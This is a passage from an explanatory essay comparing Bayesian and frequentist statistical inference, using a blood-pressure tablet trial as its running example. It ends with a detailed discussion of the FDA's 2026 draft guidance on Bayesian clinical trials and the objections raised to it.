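| 1 | 84% | 76% | 56% | 98% |
| 1.96 | 97.5% | 93% | 63% | 93% |
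| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 73% | 87% |

For the tablet, the estimate falls from 1.96 points to 1.24. Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that half of all trials with a z-value of 1.96 exaggerate the true effect by a factor of at least 1.7. The last column illustrates the averaging rule from the wells example. The usual intervals contain the true effect in 95% of all trials, but less often in trials with striking results, which are the ones people hear about.

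Shrinkage makes estimates biased in the frequentist sense. *Meta-analysis with a single study* compares this view with the Bayesian one. If we fix the true effect and imagine repeating the trial, the raw estimate is right on average and the shrunken one is too close to zero. If we instead fix the observed estimate and consider all the trials that could have produced it, the shrunken estimate is right on average, as long as the prior is correct.

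The shrunken estimates are also usually closer to the truth. *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), a post on Gelman's blog, estimates that shrinkage cuts the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) about in half, which is like doubling the number of participants. The mixture from 2020 implies a smaller reduction, by a factor of at most 1.6, if we measure each trial's error in units of its own standard error.

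### Which past trials?

We face the reference class problem again, because we have to decide which trials the tablet resembles. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) uses only 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, which are large, late-stage trials. At a z-value of 1.96, this prior divides the estimate by just 1.15 and gives a 3% probability of the wrong sign. It puts the tablet's effect at 1.70 points, compared with 1.24 if we use all the trials. Both priors come from real data, and switching between them changes the estimate more than switching from the 178-trial prior to a flat one.

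Van Zwet and colleagues expected objections from both schools. A frequentist may not accept that a new trial is a random draw from tens of thousands of old ones, and a Bayesian usually knows something more specific about the treatment. They therefore offered their method as a supplement to other analyses. A Bayesian who has reason to be optimistic about the treatment could use the probability of success it gives as a lower bound.

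Their simplest version also assumes that the signal-to-noise ratio is unrelated to the standard error. So if the tablet trial had 10,000 people instead of 100, the prior for the tablet's effect would be ten times narrower, even though the tablet would be the same. That makes sense as a description of trial design, since people may run larger trials to look for smaller effects, but it is an odd belief about one tablet.

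Missing trials are another concern. If researchers were less likely to publish weak results, the published z-values would be too spread out and the shrinkage too mild. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) finds that the Cochrane data are consistent with some publication bias, but not much.

### When an informative prior is wrong

A flat prior is unbelievable but does limited damage to the estimate of a single effect. A confident prior in the wrong place can do much more. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) sets out a classical formula for when an informative prior gives a lower mean squared error than a flat one. If δ is the distance from the prior's centre to the true effect, the informative prior wins when

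δ² ≤ 2τ² + s²

For the tablet and a prior with a standard deviation of 1 point, this means a true effect within 1.73 points of zero. The table shows what happens over many repeated trials at different true effects. With a flat prior, the mean squared error is always 1 and the coverage is always 95%.

| True effect | Mean squared error | Coverage of the 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 99% |
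| 1 point | 0.50 | 96% |
| 2 points | 1.25 | 78% |
| 4 points | 4.25 | 11% |

The intervals fail because they are in the wrong place, not because the standard error is wrong. *National Versus Domain* (2026) found the same pattern in estimates of employment rates for groups within a national survey. The method pulled each group's rate towards the national average. Its credible intervals averaged 93% coverage across groups, but some groups' intervals almost always contained the true rate and others' never did. Coverage tended to be worst for groups far from the national average, and group size mattered much less.

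Simulations in other fields gave similar results. *Recovering knot placements in Bayesian piecewise growth models with missing data* tested priors for the moment at which a person's rate of growth changes. With 50 people and complete data, informative priors centred on the right moment gave the least bias and those centred on the wrong one gave the most, so a diffuse prior was safer for anyone unsure when the change occurred.

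How much a prior shrinks a large estimate depends on the prior's shape. A normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, halves every estimate, however strong the evidence. The mixture prior from past trials includes some large effects, so it shrinks a result six standard errors from zero by only 10%. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports that ordinary shrinkage performs worse as true effects move away from the prior's centre. Its hybrid estimator performed better than the raw estimate at every distance tested, but ordinary shrinkage performed better than the hybrid when effects were small.

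### Compatibility instead of belief

A researcher who doesn't believe the flat prior and doesn't trust the alternatives can decline to assign the hypothesis a probability. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, proposes reading a p-value as a measure, from 0 to 1, of how compatible the data are with a model. Greenland and Poole had described p-values in similar terms. The model includes the hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation, such as a normal distribution and honestly reported measurements, so a low p-value may mean that one of the other assumptions is wrong.

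For the tablet, we can calculate a p-value for each possible effect.

| Hypothetical effect | Two-sided p-value | S-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 4.3 bits |
| 1 point | 0.34 | 1.6 bits |
| 1.96 points | 1 | 0 bits |
| 3.92 points | 0.05 | 4.3 bits |
| 5 points | 0.002 | 8.7 bits |

The S-value is −log₂ p. It compares the result with a run of heads from a coin that isn't biased towards heads. A p-value of 0.05 is a little more surprising than four heads in a row, which has probability 1/16 with a fair coin. Each unit of the S-value is one bit of information, whereas equal changes in the p-value can represent different amounts. A fall in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.01 adds 2 bits against the hypothesis, while a fall from 0.94 to 0.91 adds only about 0.05.

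On this reading, the interval from 0 to 3.92 contains the effects most compatible with the data, given the other assumptions. Rovetta warns against calling effects outside it incompatible, because this would bring back the division into significant and non-significant under new names. An effect of 3.93 points is almost exactly as compatible with the data as one of 3.91.

This approach needs no prior and uses the usual frequentist numbers. But effects of zero and 3.92 points are equally compatible with the data, while a Bayesian with the narrowest prior in the first table would consider values near zero about 2,000 times as probable as values near 3.92. To choose between them, Rovetta's analyst has to judge separately which models are acceptable, using subject knowledge, the quality of the data and the consequences of being wrong. This judgment uses much of what a Bayesian puts into the prior,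 but without a formula for combining it with the data.

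## Which reading suits scientific inference?

Rovetta's analyst can list the effects that fit a trial's data, but still has to decide what to conclude from them. The American statistician Richard Royall thought people often argue about statistics because they are asking different things. In *Statistical Evidence* (1997) he separated three questions: how strongly the data support one hypothesis over another, what to believe, and what to do. Neither reading of probability has the best answer to all three.

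Royall used a medical test to show how far the answers can differ. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 5% of people without it. A positive result is 18 times as probable for someone with the disease as for someone without it, so it is strong evidence of illness. But if only one person in 1,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only a 1.8% probability of being ill, so he should believe he is probably healthy. He should still take the treatment if it costs $100 and leaving the disease untreated costs $50,000, because his expected loss without treatment is about $885.

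### How strong is the evidence?

Royall measured evidence by the likelihood ratio alone, which needs no prior. He called a ratio of 8 fairly strong and a ratio of 32 strong. For comparison, if an urn holds either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black, drawing three white balls in a row, with replacement, gives a ratio of 8 in favour of the all-white urn, and drawing five gives 32.

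Evidence of this kind can support a hypothesis that nobody should believe. If someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds, that result is 52 times as probable with a trick pack containing only aces of diamonds as with a normal pack. Royall accepted that the card is strong evidence for the trick pack over the normal one. We still don't believe the pack is a trick one, because we thought that extremely improbable before we saw the card.

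The main difficulty is that most scientific hypotheses cover many values. In the tablet trial with 100 people, the data favour an effect of 1 point over no effect by a ratio of 4.3, but favour no effect over an effect of 5 points by a ratio of about 15. So "some effect" has no single ratio against "no effect" until someone decides how much weight to give each possible effect. That weighting is a prior, which Royall had hoped to keep out of this question.

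Mayo measures evidence by how hard a claim has been to pass. On her account, developed most fully in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), data support a claim only if they agree with it and would probably have agreed less well if it were false. For the claim that an effect is greater than some value θ₁,

severity = P(estimate ≤ observed estimate | effect = θ₁)

| Claim about the tablet | Severity |
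|---|---|
| It lowers blood pressure by more than 0 points | 97.5% |
| By more than 1 point | 83% |
| By more than 2 points | 48% |
| By more than 3 points | 15% |

This is more informative than calling the result significant, because it separates the well-tested claim that the tablet has some benefit from the poorly tested claim that the benefit is large. The percentages also equal the posterior probabilities from a flat prior. Mayo would reject reading them as the probability that a claim is true, because severity describes how the test would have behaved.

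Her best argument concerns researchers who search for a good result. Suppose a researcher measures 20 independent outcomes for a useless tablet and reports only the most impressive one. The chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%, so finding one is a poor test of whether the tablet works, even though the reported numbers look the same as in an honest study. A Bayesian who knows about the search can also allow for it, but only by including it in the likelihood.

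Critics reply that severity ignores how common true claims are. If an illness is very rare and healthy people test negative 95% of the time, a patient who tests positive is almost certainly healthy, even though the claim that he is ill has passed a fairly severe test. Mayo answers that the frequency of illness in a population doesn't measure how well anyone has tested a claim about one person. That is a fair answer about evidence, but a patient who knows the frequency would be foolish to ignore it. Her answer is stronger in physics, where nobody draws theories from a population with a known share of true ones.

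### What should we believe?

Subjective Bayesians have the most complete answer. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage started from a person's choices instead of her betting prices. He showed that if her preferences between actions meet certain conditions, she must act as if she assigned a probability to every event and a value to every outcome, then chose the action with the highest expected value. One condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Savage's result connects belief and action in a single theory, whereas a frequentist needs a separate argument for each kind of problem.

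Dennis Lindley defended the same view for the rest of his career. He also named a safeguard, Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible they might be mistaken. The rule is never to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that logic doesn't settle, because no evidence could then change that probability.

Critics of the subjective Bayesian reading object that science needs conclusions other people can accept. A regulator can't approve a drug just because the company's statistician believes it works. Subjective Bayesians can report how the posterior changes under several priors, and with plenty of data the differences shrink. With little data, they can only report that reasonable people still disagree. That may be accurate, but an institution that has to act still has no rule for choosing whose prior to use.

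In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2006), James Berger argued for using agreed default priors when people can't or shouldn't use personal ones. He valued these priors partly because they usually give procedures with good long-run performance. His earlier paper, *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?* (2003), described tests whose error rates equal posterior probabilities.

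Suppose researchers know that the tablet either does nothing or lowers blood pressure by exactly 3 points, and they choose whichever value is closer to the average in their trial. With a standard error of 1 point, they will wrongly choose 3 in 6.7% of trials of a useless tablet. But their average is 1.96, only slightly above the halfway mark of 1.5, so 6.7% seems too low for the risk of error in this trial.

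An average of 1.04 is as far below the halfway mark as 1.96 is above it. If the tablet does nothing, 1.04 is about four times as likely as 1.96. So among results this close to the mark, researchers testing a useless tablet reject zero 20% of the time. A Bayesian who started with even odds and saw 1.96 also gives zero a posterior probability of 20%. The frequentist can report 20% as an error rate among results with the same strength of evidence, and the Bayesian can report it as a degree of belief.

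This reconciles the two readings when there are two exact hypotheses. When a range of effects is possible, researchers again need a prior to weight them. Default priors are then open to the earlier objections that they can depend on which parameter someone wants to estimate and that often nobody believes them.

### Checking a Bayesian model against the data

George Box, Donald Rubin and Roderick Little each assigned different tasks to Bayesian and frequentist methods. In 1980, Box wrote that scientists needed Bayes' theorem to estimate parameters within a model and frequentist tests to criticise the model. His test measures how surprising the data are under the prior and the likelihood together.

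Before the doctor takes two blood pressure readings, her prior (mean 120, standard deviation 12) predicts that their average will be around 120, with a standard deviation of 12.7. An average of 140 would not be very surprising, since 12% of averages would be at least that far from 120. But only about 1 in 12,000 would be at least as far from 120 as 170 is, so if she gets an average of 170, she should question her prior or the blood pressure monitor before relying on the posterior.

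In 1984 Rubin wrote that an applied statistician should be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice". If she gives many statements a posterior probability of 95%, about 95% of them should be true. In *Calibrated Bayes* (2006), Little also argued for combining the schools, on the grounds that Bayesian methods are better for drawing conclusions once we accept a model, and frequentist ideas are better for deciding whether to accept it.

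Lindley would have objected that a coherent person does not need such tests. If she thought her monitor might be faulty, she should have included that possibility in her prior. When she changes her prior because the data surprised her, she is no longer updating the beliefs she started with. This correctly describes an ideal reasoner, but nobody can list every way an experiment might go wrong.

The tests also have a practical weakness. Rubin's version compares the data with new data simulated from the posterior, so it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. If the doctor has a flat prior and compares averages, half of the simulated averages will be above the real one whatever she observed, because the posterior is centred on the real average. She therefore has to test a feature the model has not already fitted, such as the difference between the two readings.

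Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi gave a philosophical account of this practice in 2013. They argued that Bayesians propose a model, work out its consequences, and try to find where it fails, rather than raising and lowering the probabilities of theories until they settle on the true one. They treated the prior as one of the model's assumptions, as open to refutation as the others.

Suppose a Bayesian is sure that one of von Mises's urns is either rich, with 80% white balls, or poor, with 40%, but it has 60%. She draws 1,000 times, replacing the ball each time, and gets 600 white balls. Bayes' theorem gives her odds of more than a billion to one that the urn is poor. Yet a poor urn should have given about 400 white balls, and 600 is 13 standard deviations above that. Bayes' theorem only compares the hypotheses she has thought of, so she needs a different kind of check to discover that both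 are wrong.

However, Gelman and Shalizi leave the meaning of the posterior unclear. If a researcher regards her model as a false but useful conjecture, a 95% posterior probability is what she would believe if the model were true, which is not quite what she believes about the world. Rubin's calibration partly addresses this, because 95% probabilities can at least be checked against how often they turn out to be right. For most working scientists this mixture seems the best available approach to belief, although they must judge which failures of a model are serious.

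### What should we do?

Neyman's case is strongest when people have to make many similar decisions and don't trust one another's priors. If a regulator requires a one-sided p-value below 2.5%, about 25 of every 1,000 useless drugs will pass when each is tested in one trial. Companies can't raise that rate by being optimistic about their drugs, and it protects the public even if everyone involved is wrong about how many drugs work.

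But the regulator can't tell from the guarantee how many of the approved drugs are useless, and a fixed threshold doesn't reflect how serious each kind of error is. A patient with an untreatable fatal cancer may reasonably accept a greater risk of taking a useless drug than someone with a mild headache. Neyman never required the same threshold for every problem, but choosing one requires adding to his theory a judgment of how serious the errors are and some view of which effects are likely.

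Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt took opposite sides on this question. In *Beautiful Probability* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a given set of data should change a given prior by one correct amount. He thought any method works to the extent that it approximates the correct result, and he objected to treating statistics as a set of unrelated tools. Scientists often can't do the exact calculation, but he thought a correct result still exists, just as a jumbo jet is made of atoms even though no one can calculate its flight atom by atom.

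Steinhardt replied to this attitude, which was common among readers of Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014). He pointed out that Bayesian methods are optimal only on average over the prior. When the prior is doubtful or the exact calculation is impossible, a guarantee that holds in every case may be more useful. One of his examples was online learning, in which a forecaster combines the advice of several experts without assuming any of them is right.

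Suppose ten experts each predict every day whether it will rain. The forecaster gives them equal weights, follows one chosen at random in proportion to the weights, and cuts the weight of every expert who was wrong by about 13%. Over 1,000 days, her expected number of mistakes will exceed the best expert's by at most

√(1,000 × log 10 / 2) ≈ 34

This guarantee holds for any sequence of weather, even one that an enemy planned in advance. Multiplying weights this way looks like Bayes' theorem, and a Bayesian could call the starting weights a prior. But the proof doesn't assume that one expert has the correct model, so the guarantee still holds when all ten are wrong.

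The strength of such a guarantee depends on the experts. If the best of them is wrong on 450 days out of 1,000, the guarantee is only that the method will make at most 484 mistakes, and a forecaster with real knowledge of the weather could do much better. Yudkowsky is right that a person with good prior information should use it, and that frequentist guarantees don't tell her what to believe. But as Steinhardt points out, this doesn't help someone choose a method when she has no prior she trusts. Even if a method works because it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation, that doesn't tell her which prior the ideal reasoner would have.

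### The American Statistical Association on p-values

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) published a statement on p-values, written by Ronald Wasserstein and Nicole Lazar after long discussion among statisticians of different schools. Three of its six principles correspond closely to Royall's questions:

- On evidence, a p-value by itself is not a good measure of evidence about a hypothesis.
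- On belief, a p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true.
- On action, nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

The other principles are that a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a model, that it doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect, and that researchers should report everything they tried. The statement lists Bayesian methods, likelihood ratios and confidence intervals as other approaches, without recommending one over the others.

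People who accepted these principles still disagreed about what to do next. In 2017 Daniel Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed lowering the usual threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. Their argument was partly Bayesian. By the −e *p* log *p* formula, a p-value of 0.05 favours an effect by a factor of at most about 2.5, and a p-value of 0.005 by at most about 14. Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied in 2018 that researchers should choose and justify a threshold for each study.

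In a 2019 editorial, Wasserstein, Lazar and Allen Schirm went beyond the 2016 statement and advised scientists to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". More than 800 people signed a similar appeal in *Nature*. Some readers took the editorial for the ASA's official position, so the association's president, Karen Kafadar, set up a task force. In 2021 it concluded that p-values and significance tests make scientific conclusions more rigorous when applied and interpreted properly.

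Much of the dispute over significance thresholds is about how to act, although participants often present it as being about evidence. P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 provide almost the same evidence, so the critics are right that a sharp line between them is misleading. But journals and regulators would still have to accept or reject without a threshold, and a threshold that everyone knows in advance makes it harder to adjust the standard after seeing the result.

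### What does the FDA's draft guidance ask for?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must make such decisions every week. In January 2026 it published draft guidance for companies that want to use a Bayesian analysis as the main evidence that a drug works. It had promised the industry this guidance, and had issued a similar document for medical devices in 2010. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said in the announcement that Bayesian methods help with the high costs and long timelines of drug development.

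In an ordinary frequentist trial, the chance of a false positive across all the main and secondary questions must almost always be at most 2.5%. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes a different kind of success criterion for Bayesian trials:

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the threshold that the posterior probability must exceed. The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c.

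One approach is to set a at zero and choose c so that the type I error rate stays at 2.5%. If a trial only has to show that a drug is not much worse than another, a is the agreed margin instead of zero. The vaccine trial used this approach with a minimum efficacy of 30%. The FDA suggests it for complicated designs that use Bayesian calculations for convenience, and for priors that contain no relevant information.

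Another approach is to treat the posterior probability as the probability that the drug works. If that is 98%, the probability that the drug doesn't work is 2%, and the company and the regulator decide whether 2% is small enough for the disease being treated. The FDA allows this only when the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial.

The company can also account for the consequences of the decision, either by requiring an effect large enough to outweigh the drug's risks or by minimising the expected loss from approving a bad drug or rejecting a good one. This applies Savage's theory to drug approval, but the FDA gives it only two short paragraphs.

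In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call the change for informative priors a major break from the past. They write that the FDA "still insists" on controlling type I errors for noninformative priors, but the FDA's draft says only that calibration "may be useful". In either case, a company would need the FDA's agreement to do without calibration.

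### False positives under different priors

Like Harrell, the FDA distinguishes the chance that a useless drug passes from the chance that a drug that passed is useless. For trials without a fixed type I error rate, it asks companies to simulate drugs whose true effects are drawn from a "design prior" and count how often the conclusion is right. The design prior can differ from the prior used in the final analysis, so reviewers can see what happens if the company's assumptions are wrong.

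The tablet shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a trial has a standard error of 1 point and succeeds if the average reduction is more than 1.96 points, which makes the type I error rate 2.5% in every row.

| Design prior for the tablet's effect | Chance of success | Share of successes that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Normal around 3 points, standard deviation 2 | 68% | less than 0.1% |
| Normal around 0 points, standard deviation 1 | 8% | 4% |
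| 90% chance of no effect, 10% chance of 3 points | 11% | 21% |

The last column gives what patients would most like to know, which no type I error rate can provide. But it ranges from almost zero to a fifth, depending on an assumption that can't be checked from the trial itself. A single figure from the company's favourite prior would therefore mean little, so the FDA's request for several design priors, including pessimistic ones, is essential.

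### Borrowing from earlier trials

Most of the draft concerns informative priors, which companies mainly want so that they can use results from other trials. For example, the maker of Rebyota combined data from its final trial and an earlier one in the main analysis. Rebyota is made from donated gut bacteria and prevents a type of bowel infection from returning. The FDA approved it in 2022.

Companies must justify such a prior in far more detail than a vague one. The FDA wants them to choose their methods in advance, look for unfavourable evidence as well as favourable, and explain why the earlier patients resemble the new ones. It also usually expects them to give the earlier data less weight. Otherwise, it notes, adult results alone would often meet the usual criteria for approving a drug for children, whatever happened in the children's trial.

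Suppose the tablet lowered blood pressure by an average of 4 points in 400 adults, with a standard error of 0.5. Researchers then test it in 25 children and get an estimate with a standard error of 2. The table gives the posterior probability that the tablet lowers children's blood pressure, for three possible results. The "fixed discount" raises the adults' likelihood to the power 1/20, so that 400 adults count as 20 children. The "mixture" assigns 50% prior probability to the adult results applying in full and 50% to a vague prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points.

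| Average reduction in children | Children only, flat prior | Fixed discount | Mixture | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 97.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 point | 69% | 94% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| −2 points (an increase) | 16% | 67% | 22% | over 99.9% |

When the children respond like the adults, both discounted priors raise the probability to the same level. When the children's blood pressure rises, the fixed discount still makes the tablet look promising, while the mixture gives the adult data little weight. The FDA calls the mixture a dynamic method and notes that such methods protect better against a misleading prior, though they give the company more settings to choose.

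Borrowing also raises the type I error rate. With the fixed discount and a required probability of 97.5%, a tablet that had no effect in children would pass about 15% of the time instead of 2.5%. The FDA advises against using this increase to measure how much a trial borrows. Its main reason is that someone who thinks the adult results are relevant already expects an effect, so it is inconsistent to judge her prior by assuming there is none.

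That is a good reason not to hold every such trial to 2.5%, but the 15% is still worth knowing because it describes what would happen if the adult results turned out not to apply. The FDA seems to agree, since it asks companies to simulate conflicts between the prior and the data, including the case of no effect in the new patients.

### Objections to the draft

Sander Greenland, who with Charles Poole defended the flat-prior reading of p-values, worries about companies skewing the prior. In Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), he says that researchers sometimes call a prior "weakly informative" when it pushes the result strongly in one direction, and that the term has no standard definition. An FDA spokeswoman answered that the agency's own review is the main safeguard. John Scott, a senior FDA official, acknowledged that two scientists in the same field could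 reasonably judge prior information differently, and that FDA divisions might too.

A reader's comment below the article includes part of a submission to the FDA with a practical remedy. It asks companies to report the prior, the information in the data alone, and the posterior side by side. For the tablet trial and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 points, a short version would look like this:

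| Percentile of the effect | Prior | Data alone (confidence distribution) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5th | −3.92 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 10th | −2.56 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 50th | 0.00 | 1.96 | 1.57 |
| 90th | 2.56 | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| 97.5th | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.32 |

This is a good suggestion because it separates Royall's question about evidence from his question about belief. A reader who rejects the company's prior can still use the column for the data. In its draft, the FDA already asks companies to measure the prior's influence, for example as an equivalent number of patients, and to repeat the analysis with other priors, but doesn't require this comparison.

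Companies mostly wanted more freedom and clearer rules. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that two industry groups, PhRMA and BIO, feared the FDA draft guidance's emphasis on children and rare diseases would make Bayesian methods look like a niche tool. They also thought its documentation demands might discourage companies from using these methods. PhRMA particularly objected to requests for detailed justification of noninformative priors, on the grounds that these have fewer assumptions to justify. This is too generous to noninformative priors because, as the FDA warns, a supposedly neutral prior can greatly affect the results for a small trial or a transformed parameter.

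BIO and the cancer researchers' association AACR (2026) both asked when the FDA will expect a company to control the type I error rate and when it will accept the posterior probability directly. The lack of a clear answer is the most important gap in the draft. The FDA explains what each approach is suited to but leaves the choice to case-by-case discussion, so a company can't tell in advance which standard it will have to meet. The drug company EMD Serono wanted clearer rules for looking at the data during a trial when there is no type I error rate to control.

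Other critics thought the draft focuses too much on the prior. ISPE, a society of researchers who study the effects of medicines in large populations, complained that it doesn't discuss likelihood functions. The FDA defines the likelihood and asks companies to check its assumptions, but it gives far less advice on choosing one than on choosing a prior. Gelman and colleagues likewise stress that a valid model of the data matters as much as a justified prior. A wrong likelihood can mislead Bayesians and frequentists equally, as when everyone believed the blood pressure readings were twice as precise as they were.

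In a comment on Witold Więcek's blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a reader called Deborah objected that the FDA moves from a prior that summarises a "state of belief" to a posterior "chance of ineffectiveness". She wanted the FDA to describe both as states of belief. She has a point, since a reader could easily take a 2% chance of ineffectiveness to mean that 2% of such drugs fail. It would mean that only if the prior matched the real mix of drugs, which the simulations with different design priors are meant to test.

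The guidance is not binding, and the FDA asked for comments by March 13, 2026, before starting work on a final version. It does not appear to have published one by early December. A talk in May, *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), still treated the guidance as a draft, but praised it as the first FDA document in which trials are judged by purely Bayesian measures of performance. China's regulator released its own guidance on Bayesian methods soon after the FDA's draft, according to Duke-Margolis' *RWE Collaborative Comment Letter on Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials* (2026). The European Medicines Agency plans to finish a paper on the subject in June 2028.
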